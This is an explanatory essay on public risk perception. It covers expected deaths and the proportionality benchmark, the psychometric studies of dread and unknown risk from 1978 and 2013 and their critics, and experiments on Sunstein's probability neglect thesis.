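# Dread, catastrophic potential and probability neglect in public judgments of small risks

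## What does it mean to overreact to a small risk?

Public fear of a hazard often has little to do with how many people it kills. Air travel in the United States is a familiar example. No one died in a crash on a major scheduled airline there in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. On January 29, 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft, and in November a UPS cargo plane crashed on takeoff from Louisville, killing its crew of three and 12 people on the ground, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). The Washington collision was the country's worst air disaster in almost 25 years, according to FOX 29's *Deadly U.S. plane crashes in 2025* (2025).

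Road crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the same year, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. That is about 100 people a day, or the toll of the Washington collision roughly every 16 hours. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the newest figure, 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, which the agency could present as good news because deaths had fallen.

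Americans drive far more than they fly, so raw counts don't show which trip is safer. But flying is also safer when compared trip by trip. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, call flying "much safer than driving" and worry that heavy airport security could cause more deaths than it prevents by pushing travelers onto the roads. Yet many people who drive every day without worrying are afraid to fly.

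The systematic study of such fears grew out of the 1970s disputes over nuclear power. Engineers calculated that reactor accidents were extremely unlikely, but much of the public was not persuaded. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein put the question of the time, "how safe is safe enough?", to ordinary people, partly by asking them to rate hazards on numerical scales.

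### Expected deaths

A risk consists of a possible harm and the probability of that harm, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose a pollutant gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it in a given year. No single person has much to worry about, but for the population as a whole the expected deaths are:

300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 300 a year

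The same multiplication works for a single large event. An accident with a one in a thousand chance each year of killing 300,000 people also has 300 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year it would kill nobody. Expected deaths are an average, so two risks can have the same number of expected deaths but very different patterns of actual deaths.

Decision analysts call a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort. In a country of about 340 million people, 36,640 road deaths a year come to roughly 108 micromorts for the average resident, while the imaginary pollutant adds one.

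### The proportionality benchmark

To judge whether people overreact to a risk, economists commonly measure their willingness to pay, the most they say they would pay to reduce or remove the risk. The standard benchmark is that, for very small risks, this amount should rise nearly in proportion to the probability removed. Someone who would pay $20 to escape a one-in-a-million chance of death should pay about $200 to escape a chance of one in 100,000.

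The reasoning comes from expected utility theory. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, describe it as the leading account of how a rational person would choose protection. The person assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good they consider it. For each available action, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. They then choose the action with the highest total.

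Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo (2017), in *Peeling back the onion*, apply this to the risk of death. Let A be the utility of being alive with one's present wealth, and D the utility of dying and leaving that wealth to heirs. Cutting the probability of death by a small amount *e* raises expected utility by *e* × (A − D). Paying a sum P lowers it by about P × *m*, where *m* is the utility of one dollar, averaged over the chances of living and dying. The most the person would pay is the sum at which gain and cost balance:

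P ≈ *e* × (A − D) / *m*

For small payments, the fraction (A − D)/*m* does not depend on *e*, so doubling the risk reduction doubles the payment. Economists call this fraction the value per statistical life. If a person would pay $20 to reduce the risk of death by one in a million, the value is $20 million.

Some people would pay to avoid a small risk of death roughly in proportion to its probability. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), which uses a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, describes an expert who stated what he would pay to avoid chances of death between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000. His answers stayed within a factor of two of strict proportionality, with a median of $20 million per statistical life. However, he was only one person, and he had not been frightened before he answered.

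Proportionality is only approximate, and it fails once risks become large. A person who pays $20 to avoid one chance in a million does not have $10 million to spend on avoiding one chance in two. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) describes a second complication, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. Someone who will probably die whatever happens has little reason to save money, and so will pay more for the same cut in risk. Neither problem matters much at one in a million.

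The benchmark is a normative assumption, a claim about how people ought to respond, and nothing so far shows that they must follow it. It is only as good as the theory behind it. A serious defense of that theory starts from one of its axioms, that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Slovic and colleagues explain that a trader can exploit someone who breaks this axiom by also preferring C to A. The trader can charge a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A back for C, leaving the person with C again and three cents poorer.

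Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo note that proportionality does not require the whole theory, only that preferences be roughly linear in probability over small ranges. It can fail for people who pay nothing until a risk reduction is big enough to seem meaningful to them. Such people are not obviously confused, since a life spent attending to every one-in-a-million danger would be a poor one. But if all 300 million people exposed to the pollutant reason this way, none of them will pay to prevent the 300 expected deaths.

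The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued each life at $50,000 when he considered the remote possibility that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. He chose such a low figure because he assumed that people's willingness to pay to avoid a minute risk falls faster than its probability. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, rejects this adjustment on the ground that a life is worth the same however unlikely its loss. It restores a conventional value of $5 million, 100 times Posner's figure. Posner based his argument on how people would behave, while the article bases its argument on what a life is worth, so better data on behavior would not settle the disagreement.

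### Four meanings of "overreaction"

Imagine a traveler who has to go 600 miles and drives because she refuses to fly. Her friends say she is overreacting, which could mean any of four things.

She may overestimate the probability, believing that airliners crash far more often than they do. This is the easiest mistake to describe, but it cannot always be established, because someone has to know the right number. That number is known for air travel, but for a suspected carcinogen, scientists may have to extrapolate from a few hundred mice given enormous doses. Zeckhauser and Sunstein observe that one researcher's estimate can be 100 times another's. They add that official estimates can also be too high when analysts combine several cautious assumptions.

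A person may also know the correct probability and give it too much weight. This is probability weighting, a central idea of prospect theory, the account of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They illustrated it with a forced game of Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to reduce the number of bullets in the revolver from one to none than from four to three, although each change removes a one-in-six chance of death. The dead-anyway effect is a reason to pay more when there are four bullets, because money is worth less to someone who will probably die.

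It is uncertain how much people inflate tiny probabilities. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) extrapolates a weighting curve fitted to typical experimental subjects down to one in a million and gets a weight of 0.002, which is 2,000 times the actual probability. But nobody has measured such weights for probabilities below 1%. People also do not always give rare events too much weight. Mankaï, Marchand and Le (2024), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks*, pooled studies of what people say they would pay to insure against unlikely but severe losses. The average was only 87% of the expected loss, although anyone who dislikes risk should be willing to pay more than 100%.

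Another traveler ignores the probability altogether. She refuses to fly because she pictures the aircraft falling, and she would refuse just as firmly if flying became ten times safer. Sunstein calls this probability neglect.

Finally, the disagreement may be about values. The traveler may accept the figures, weigh them correctly and still hold that some deaths matter more than others. Several minutes of helpless terror in a falling plane may seem to her much worse than a sudden death at the wheel. Her choice to drive is then consistent, provided she thinks the death in the plane is worse by at least the same factor by which driving is more likely to kill her. That factor may be very large, and she might balk at it when she sees it written down, but death rates alone can't show that she is wrong. Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar argument at a 1994 confirmation hearing, in remarks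 that Sunstein (2001) quotes at length in *The Laws of Fear*. Biden said that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do but fear reactors more anyway, and that it was presumptuous of experts to suppose a cost-benefit analysis would change their minds.

People can disagree about whether a reaction is an overreaction. Zeckhauser and Sunstein list indignation at risks that other people impose as one cause of overreaction. But someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to endanger a stranger would consider that indignation a reason to react more strongly.

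A researcher can learn which of the four is at work by changing the probability, since any of them could explain a single refusal to fly. Suppose the researcher tells the traveler the true risk of a flight and asks how much she would pay to avoid it, once when the risk is one in a million and once when it is one in 100,000. The dollar amounts here are invented, and only the pattern across each row matters.

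| What lay behind the refusal | Pays to avoid 1 in 1,000,000 | Pays to avoid 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief, now corrected | $20 | $200 |
| Probability weighting | $100 | $275 |
| Probability neglect | $500 | $500 |
| Judgment that this death is three times as bad | $60 | $600 |

The weighting row follows the typical curve above, where a tenfold rise in a tiny probability multiplies its weight by only about 2.75. The last row meets the proportionality benchmark exactly. That benchmark limits how a person's payment changes with the probability of a given death, but not how bad that death is. Real answers are messier than the table because one person can have several of these reactions at once, and a flat row can also come from difficulty with small numbers.

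### Availability and affect

Availability, one of two psychological mechanisms that come up throughout the research on these reactions, is the habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kahneman and Tversky identified it in the early 1970s. In one of their demonstrations, people expected a page to contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the next-to-last letter, which is impossible because every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. Availability is a reasonable rule of thumb because common events are usually easier to recall, but it misleads people when something other than frequency, such as a film or a week of news coverage, makes an event memorable.

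Slovic and colleagues summarize the best-known evidence on risk, a study of 41 causes of death. The researchers told people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate how many died from each of the other 40 causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed more people than diabetes. In a follow-up, people judged which of two causes was deadlier and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 or more, they were wrong about one time in eight.

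The general flattening of the estimates is weak evidence for availability, since people who are guessing tend to stay near the one figure they have. The departures from that trend are stronger evidence. The causes people overestimated were mostly dramatic, such as fires and homicides, while those they underestimated, such as stroke and emphysema, kill one person at a time and attract little notice.

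Zeckhauser and Sunstein see the same process after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission investigating the accident expected the released radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly averted reactor disaster, had come out that month, and in their account the accident ended the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. They probably overstate its effect, because reactor orders had already been falling for several years.

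Availability can also make people complacent. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of everything that might stop a car from starting. People who saw a version with half the causes deleted thought it was about as complete as others thought the full version was, and professional mechanics did little better. Sunstein similarly reports that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline steadily as memories fade.

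Affect is the quick feeling that something is good or bad, which comes before any deliberate assessment. Slovic's term "affect heuristic" refers to using that feeling as a shortcut to judge risk. Availability mainly affects beliefs about probability, whereas affect can influence any part of the judgment. A traveler's dread of flying may lead her to overestimate the chance of a crash or to ignore the chance altogether. It may also reflect only how much she would mind dying that way, in which case she has made no statistical error.

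## Which features make a hazard seem risky?

Fear of a hazard may depend on something other than its death toll, and an early candidate was whether people choose the risk. In 1969 Chauncey Starr compared the deaths and benefits from several industries and activities. He assumed that society had reached a sensible balance between the two by trial and error, so that the risks people already lived with showed what they found acceptable. He concluded that the public would tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that brought the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a paper from the early 1980s, that their own work grew out of doubts about Starr's assumptions. They decided to ask people about their preferences directly instead of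 inferring them from statistics.

### The 1978 study, step by step

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues (1978) asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study almost unchanged and describe each step.

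Some participants judged only risk and others only benefit. Those judging risk considered the chance of dying from each item, including indirect deaths, such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations. They ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item scored 20 was twice as risky as one scored 10. Those judging benefit scored the items in the same way, considering jobs, money, enjoyment and health and ignoring the risks. Everyone then decided whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be.

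Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, each for a feature that researchers thought might influence judgments of risk. The table gives the average ratings of three items from the 2013 repeat of the study.

| Scale | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
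| Known (1) to unknown (7) to those exposed | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) to science | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

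The researchers averaged the ratings across people, which left 270 numbers, one for each hazard on each scale. The averaging removed any information about how individuals disagreed with each other.

The nine scales overlap, and factor analysis summarizes the overlap. It starts from correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that they move in perfect step, in the same or opposite directions, and 0 means no such pattern. In the 2013 ratings, the more people dreaded a hazard, the more likely they thought its accidents were to be fatal (0.75) and the more they saw it as killing many people at once (0.68). Hazards that were poorly understood by the people exposed to them also tended to be poorly known to science (0.85), delayed in their effects (0.77) and new (0.86). But catastrophic potential had almost no correlation with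 how well exposed people understood a hazard (−0.09). Most of the nine scales therefore form two loose groups.

Factor analysis replaces such bundles with a few composite scores, called factors, that preserve as much of the variation in the original ratings as possible. Each scale has a loading on each factor, which is its correlation with the composite. The square of a loading is the share of that scale's variation that the factor captures, and the average of the squares across all nine scales is the factor's share of the total variation. In the 1978 study, one factor captured 59% of the total and another 21%. The researchers then plotted each hazard as a point on a map, using its scores on the two factors. Researchers choose a name for each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it.

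### Dread and unknown risk

The two factors are now known as dread and unknown risk. In 1978, nuclear power stood far apart from the other hazards on both. On the larger map that Slovic and colleagues drew soon afterwards, commercial aviation, dams and nerve gas are among the hazards that people dread but understand. Bicycles, cars and power mowers score low on both factors. Microwave ovens and antibiotics are poorly understood but not much dreaded.

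In their 1978 analysis, Fischhoff and colleagues called the factor for new and poorly understood hazards "technological risk" and the other, which consisted mostly of the likelihood of death, "severity". Involuntariness had a loading of 0.89 on technological risk and only 0.03 on severity, and controllability followed a similar pattern. Even the rating of dread loaded slightly more on technological risk (0.67) than on severity (0.60). These results contradict the usual account, which puts lack of choice and lack of control in the dread factor. The original names describe the two factors better than the later names do.

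The familiar grouping came from a larger study, with 175 participants, 90 hazards and 18 scales. Its dread factor covered hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic, fatal, unfair in who bears the risk and threatening to future generations. Its unknown-risk factor covered hazards that were new, hard to observe and poorly understood, with delayed effects. Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987) presented this grouping in *Science*, and hundreds of later papers have used it, on subjects from bird flu to genetically modified food. The factors changed little when researchers divided nuclear power into narrower items, such as uranium mining and reactor accidents. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

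The dread factor mattered more for policy. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

The unknown-risk factor had its clearest effect on how people reacted to accidents. For each of 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how far it would warn that similar or worse accidents might follow. The ratings correlated at 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown-risk factor and 0.92 with the two combined, and at 0.94 with how serious the students thought the accident was. A fatal accident at a poorly understood plant may be evidence that the plant is more dangerous than anyone supposed, whereas people learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice. The students' answers are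 therefore partly reasonable inferences about future deaths, even though all the accidents had the same death toll.

### Risk ratings and death counts

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether laypeople rate the wrong hazards as risky because they don't know how many people each one kills. They gave the list of 30 hazards to League members, college students, members of a business and professional club, and experts. They found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. Some were counts of known victims, while others, such as the one for nuclear power, were calculated from uncertain assumptions. The researchers then compared the estimates with each group's ratings of risk.

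| Group | Correlation of risk ratings with annual deaths | Rank of motor vehicles | Rank of X-rays | Rank of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 | 2 | 22 | 1 |
| Students | 0.50 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Club members | 0.56 | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| Experts | 0.92 | 1 | 7 | 20 |

The experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths. Laypeople did not, though their ratings were clearly related to deaths. Ignorance of the death tolls doesn't fully explain the difference. When asked to estimate annual deaths, laypeople gave answers that were somewhat like the technical estimates but differed from their own ratings of risk. The League members and students were evidently considering more than deaths in an average year, although whether that makes their judgments better or worse than the experts' is disputed.

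Respondents were thinking partly of disasters. The researchers also asked them how many more people would die in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than 25% gave answers implying at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it in any year were about 2 million to 1. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because prompt deaths exclude later cancers. But most of the gap is a disagreement about how much harm a reactor accident can do, which better evidence could in principle settle.

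Four judgments almost fully predicted the risk ratings of League members and students: their estimates of deaths in a normal year, their estimates for a disastrous year, their ratings of dread and their ratings of how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The multiple correlation, which measures how well a combination of predictors matches the outcome, was 0.95. All the predictors except dread, which is a feeling, concern how deadly the hazard is.

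### The same questions in 2013

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber asked a more varied group of Americans to rate the 30 hazards. They recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and removed eight who clearly had not read the instructions. The remaining 75 all rated the hazards on the nine scales, but only 33 of them also rated risk, while the other 42 rated benefit.

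The order of the hazards had hardly changed. The rank correlation with 1978, which compares only the order, was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top for risk, and vaccinations, home appliances and food coloring were near the bottom. Two small samples, drawn in different ways 35 years apart, would not agree this closely if the ratings were mostly noise.

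Two factors again summarized the nine scales, and together they captured 84% of the variation. The unknown-risk factor accounted for 47% and the dread factor for 37%, a more even split than in 1978. This time involuntary and uncontrollable hazards scored high on the dread factor, as in the larger studies. Nuclear power had fallen to tenth out of 30 on unknown risk, though it remained highly dreaded.

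The figure of 84% is the share of the variation in the nine scales that the two factors explain, not the share of perceived risk, and it would be just as high if the scales had nothing to do with risk. The factors explained 60% of the variation in the risk ratings when Fox-Glassman and Weber used them as predictors. More dreaded hazards seemed riskier, as expected, but hazards that scored higher on unknown risk seemed less risky, and the two effects were about the same size. The second result is the opposite of the common summary that people fear whatever is new and mysterious. The list of hazards helps to explain it, because it includes police work, firefighting, smoking and driving, which are old and well understood but which people rated as dangerous.

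The link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety also disappeared. In 1978 the two correlated at 0.66 among people who had rated risk and 0.75 among those who had rated benefit. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 30 items. Confusion or some fault in the data is at least as likely to explain the change as Americans coming to accept known dangers. Some of the answers are hard to believe. On average, the people who had rated risk wanted skiing to be 12 times safer and were satisfied with smoking as it was. Fox-Glassman and Weber had also found in a pilot that people struggled with this task. The earlier finding about dread and regulation therefore needs a better test.

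### Choice, control and novelty

In a 1978 study, only two of the nine scales, dread and the likelihood of death, had a significant correlation with perceived risk. Lack of choice appears in almost every list of features that make a risk seem worse, but the correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk was only 0.08. The correlations for controllability (−0.04) and newness (0.05) were also close to zero.

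The 1978 correlations are evidence against the claim that people see a risk as bigger because they have not chosen it. They do not refute Starr, whose claim was about which risks people accept. Someone can think an imposed risk is no larger than a chosen one but still object to it far more.

Two of Fox-Glassman and Weber's results support the usual view that hazards seem riskier when they are involuntary, new, uncontrollable and less known to the people exposed, and two contradict it just as clearly. They used multiple regression, which estimates how perceived risk changes with one scale while the others stay fixed. On a measure where average ratings ran from 17 to 77, perceived risk rose by 10.2 points for each step toward involuntary and by 14.4 points for each step toward new. But it also rose by 14.7 points for each step toward controllable and by 17.3 points for each step toward better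 known to the people exposed. The ratings of dread and of the likelihood of death, the strongest predictors in 1978, had no significant effect of their own.

Taken literally, the coefficients are very odd. Involuntary hazards are usually uncontrollable too (the correlation in these data was 0.80). If one hazard is a step more involuntary and a step less controllable than another, but otherwise the same, the regression adds 10.2 points for the first difference and subtracts 14.7 for the second. It therefore predicts that the first hazard will seem 4.5 points *less* risky.

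To separate two features that usually occur together, a regression has to rely on the few hazards where they come apart. People rated electric power as fairly involuntary (4.2) but moderately controllable (4.1), and commercial aviation as more voluntary (2.9) but hard to control (2.7). A change in the ratings of a handful of such items could shift the coefficients substantially. The statistical cost is easy to calculate for a single pair of scales. When two predictors correlate at *r*, the margin of error on each coefficient grows by a factor of at least:

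1/√(1 − *r*²)

Newness and knowledge among those exposed had a correlation of *r* = 0.86, which made the margins of error for their coefficients about twice as large as they would have been for unrelated scales. The true increase is larger, because each scale also overlaps with the other seven. There were also only 30 hazards from which to estimate nine coefficients and a constant.

The four coefficients were statistically significant in tests that allow for this extra error. But the tests assume that the 30 hazards are a random sample of hazards in general, which they are not. A list with fewer dangerous jobs and sports might well have changed the coefficients' signs.

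Results based on more hazards should be more stable. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalyzed 84 of the 90 hazards from the larger study. Involuntary hazards and newer hazards scored higher on both dread and perceived risk when each feature was considered alone. But voluntariness and newness had almost no effect on either score once the analysis included other ratings, such as effects on future generations and whether the people at risk were also the ones who benefited. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that voluntariness may have been a proxy for fairness or personal benefit. Their regression does not directly test the 2013 results because it left out the scales for control and scientific knowledge. Still, the apparent effect of involuntariness almost disappeared in the larger set of hazards, which is a reason to distrust it in the smaller one.

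Gregory and Mendelsohn also separate dread from perceived risk, which many writers treat as interchangeable. Expected deaths were the second-strongest predictor of perceived risk, after effects on future generations, but barely predicted dread. Catastrophic potential was associated with higher dread but, if anything, slightly lower perceived risk. They attribute the latter to smoking and drinking, which kill one person at a time but were among the hazards people rated riskiest. Hazards that people enjoyed or thought economically useful scored lower on both measures, even though the risk question concerned only the chance of dying.

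### How much do averages hide?

All of these results describe average ratings, and averaging makes relationships look stronger than they are for any one person. Suppose that each person's rating of a hazard consists of a part that everyone shares and a personal part that differs from one individual to the next. Let the shared part have a variance of 1, variance being the standard measure of how widely numbers are spread, and let the personal part have a variance of 4. A theory that predicted the shared part perfectly would explain this much of one person's ratings:

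1/(1 + 4) = 20%

If 75 people's ratings are averaged, the personal parts mostly cancel out, and the variance that comes from them falls to 4/75. The same theory now explains:

1/(1 + 4/75) ≈ 95%

These numbers are invented, but they are close to the ones in dispute. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the most persistent critic of averaging, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the psychometric model leaves most differences in perceived risk unexplained. He gives little weight to its many replications because, he says, almost all of them used the same misleading method. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* reports that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in individuals' judgments of risk, and perhaps 15% of the variance in their tolerance of a risk or their demand for its reduction.

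Slovic and colleagues noticed the problem early and published figures that show it. Using ratings from 95 laypeople, they calculated each feature's correlation with perceived risk in two ways. The first compared average ratings across the 30 hazards. The second compared different people's ratings of a single hazard, to see whether those who dreaded it more also thought it riskier.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across 30 hazards, using averages | Across people, mean for 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power only |
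|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of death | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Wish for risk reduction | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.68 corresponds to 46% of the variance, and one of 0.19 to less than 4%. Slovic and colleagues called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals, and they gave reasons to expect low correlations even if the theory is right. People make careless mistakes, and some avoid extreme numbers while others use them freely. If everyone in a group dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some of them think it riskier than others do. They also cited a survey on nuclear power that sought out people who would disagree, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers. The answers of its 367 respondents showed many of the same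 relationships as the averaged data.

The defenders' better argument is that the critics changed two things at once. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates the results. But most studies that stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. The 1978 study was designed to explain why a woman fears nuclear power more than bicycles, not why she fears it more than her neighbor does. The table above has the same flaw, since its first column compares hazards and the other two compare people. Researchers can avoid it by analyzing each person's ratings of many hazards separately.

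Later results support the model more strongly than the 20% figure does. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the usual factors explain more about individuals than researchers had thought. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, surveyed 201 people in Norfolk, England, about 13 risks. Each person rated nine characteristics of the risks, and these ratings explained up to 50% of the variation in individual judgments. People's broader views of society, which are decisive according to a rival theory, explained at most 14%.

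The psychometric maps are good evidence about how groups rank hazards, so they can help an official judge whether a new waste site will alarm a town. They are much weaker evidence about why a particular person is afraid, such as a traveler who fears flying.

### What the dread scales measure

Sjöberg also objects that researchers have not measured dread properly, and the wording of the questions supports him. On the dread scale, participants rate whether a risk is one that people can think about "reasonably calmly" or one for which they have great dread. Because the question is about people in general, a participant can answer it without feeling anything. The other scales in the dread factor concern choice, control, the number killed at once and the likelihood of death, none of which is an emotion. Participants also judged "risk" as the risk of dying. Hazards that are more likely to kill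 people should score higher on that, so part of the link between the dread factor and perceived risk is nearly true by definition.

Griffiths (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Judging dread*, tested whether emotion plays any part in ratings on the dread scales. The study gave 1,838 people from 28 countries questionnaires based on these scales, worded in either neutral or emotional language. If the scales measured feeling, the emotional wording should have raised the ratings. It mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. Judgments of how severe the consequences would be, which contributed most to predicting how bad people expected the outcome to be, did not change. Griffiths concludes that the dread factor is primarily "an unemotional measure" of severity. Emotional wording on a questionnaire is a weak substitute for real fear, so the experiment may have missed effects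 that frightened people would show. Even so, a high score on the dread factor is not by itself evidence that emotion has overwhelmed someone's judgment.

The scales can also miss features, because participants can rate only those that researchers thought to include. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, argues that a major omission is the sense that a technology tampers with nature. Questions can also create a concern that people would not have raised themselves. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey on industrial plants in which people answered in their own words and none mentioned future generations, although that feature is prominent when it appears as a scale. In another study, people who directly judged how similar 18 hazards were put homicide close to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs.

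## Does strong feeling make people ignore probability?

In the psychometric studies, people rated each hazard as it stood, so the results could not show how people would respond if a dreaded hazard became ten times more or less likely. Experiments that vary the probability can test whether people with strong feelings about a harm respond less to the change than people without such feelings.

### Sunstein's claim

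In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when strong emotions are involved, "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". These experiments test that claim. Sunstein was writing in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which had led many Americans to stop flying. He pointed out that some people who avoid flying after a crash admit that the risk is exceedingly small.

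Sunstein writes that large differences in probability often change what people do, but that when emotions are engaged, they change it far less than standard theory predicts. He also expected probability neglect to shrink when people notice what they give up for safety. He cites an unpublished study in which frequent flyers were willing to give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an airline disaster.

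The thesis therefore has a strong form, that frightened people ignore probability, and a weak form, that they respond to it too little. The weak form is easier to defend, but evidence for it does not show that anyone ignores probability, because people who merely give small probabilities too much weight also respond too little to changes in them.

Ignoring probability can also make people less afraid than they should be. Sunstein suggests that people who feel warmly about cigarettes, alcohol or herbal cures are unlikely to think about the risks, even when the probability of harm is not low.

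In theory, probability neglect is easy to distinguish from availability. Learning the true probability of a crash should reassure a traveler who overestimates it because she remembers a recent crash, but not a traveler who neglects probability.

Sunstein concedes that probability neglect and availability are often hard to separate in practice, and some of his own evidence illustrates the difficulty. People in one study offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, although the second policy includes the first. He argues that the word "terrorism" evokes images that crowd out thoughts of probability. But the effect may also come from availability, if the word reminds people of a way to die that they would otherwise have overlooked and so makes death on the flight seem more likely.

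Another of his examples has a similar problem. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting estimates of a risk, one from industry and one from government, and they treated the higher estimate as more informative whichever side it came from. This shows that alarming information strongly influences what people believe about a probability, but not that they ignore the probability once they have formed a belief.

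The better experiments therefore state the probability. Participants may not fully believe the number, but everyone in a group starts with the same one.

### Electric shocks and a movie star's kiss

The best-known experiment comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Other people imagined a chance of losing $20. Each person gave the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein reports the median payments:

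| Chance of the bad outcome | Losing $20 | Electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose 99-fold, from 1% to 99%, the payment to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, while the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. People paid much more to avoid a 1% chance of the shock than a 1% chance of the loss, but less to avoid a 99% chance of the shock than a 99% chance of the loss. Simply disliking the shock more than the loss would not produce that reversal.

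A third figure makes the strong form of the thesis look less plausible. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention that the median payment to avoid a *certain* shock was $19.86. If that is what the shock was worth to people, they paid 35% of its value to avoid a 1% chance of it and 50% to avoid a 99% chance. Raising the probability from 99% to 100% therefore added about as much to the payment as raising it from 0% to 99%. A person who ignored probability completely would have no reason to pay twice as much to avoid a certain shock as to avoid a 99% chance of one. However, different groups gave these answers, so some of the jump may reflect random differences between them.

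The jump fits the explanation Rottenstreich and Hsee preferred. They proposed that people use probabilities for both kinds of outcome but distort them more when the outcome arouses feeling, so that any move away from impossibility or certainty has a large effect and changes in between have a small one. Sunstein drew on their paper for his thesis, but the paper's own theory is an extreme form of probability weighting.

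Another experiment tested the same theory on pleasant outcomes. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When the choice was between a 1% chance of each prize, 70% chose the kiss. The theory predicts this reversal because an exciting prize should lose less of its appeal than money does as it becomes unlikely.

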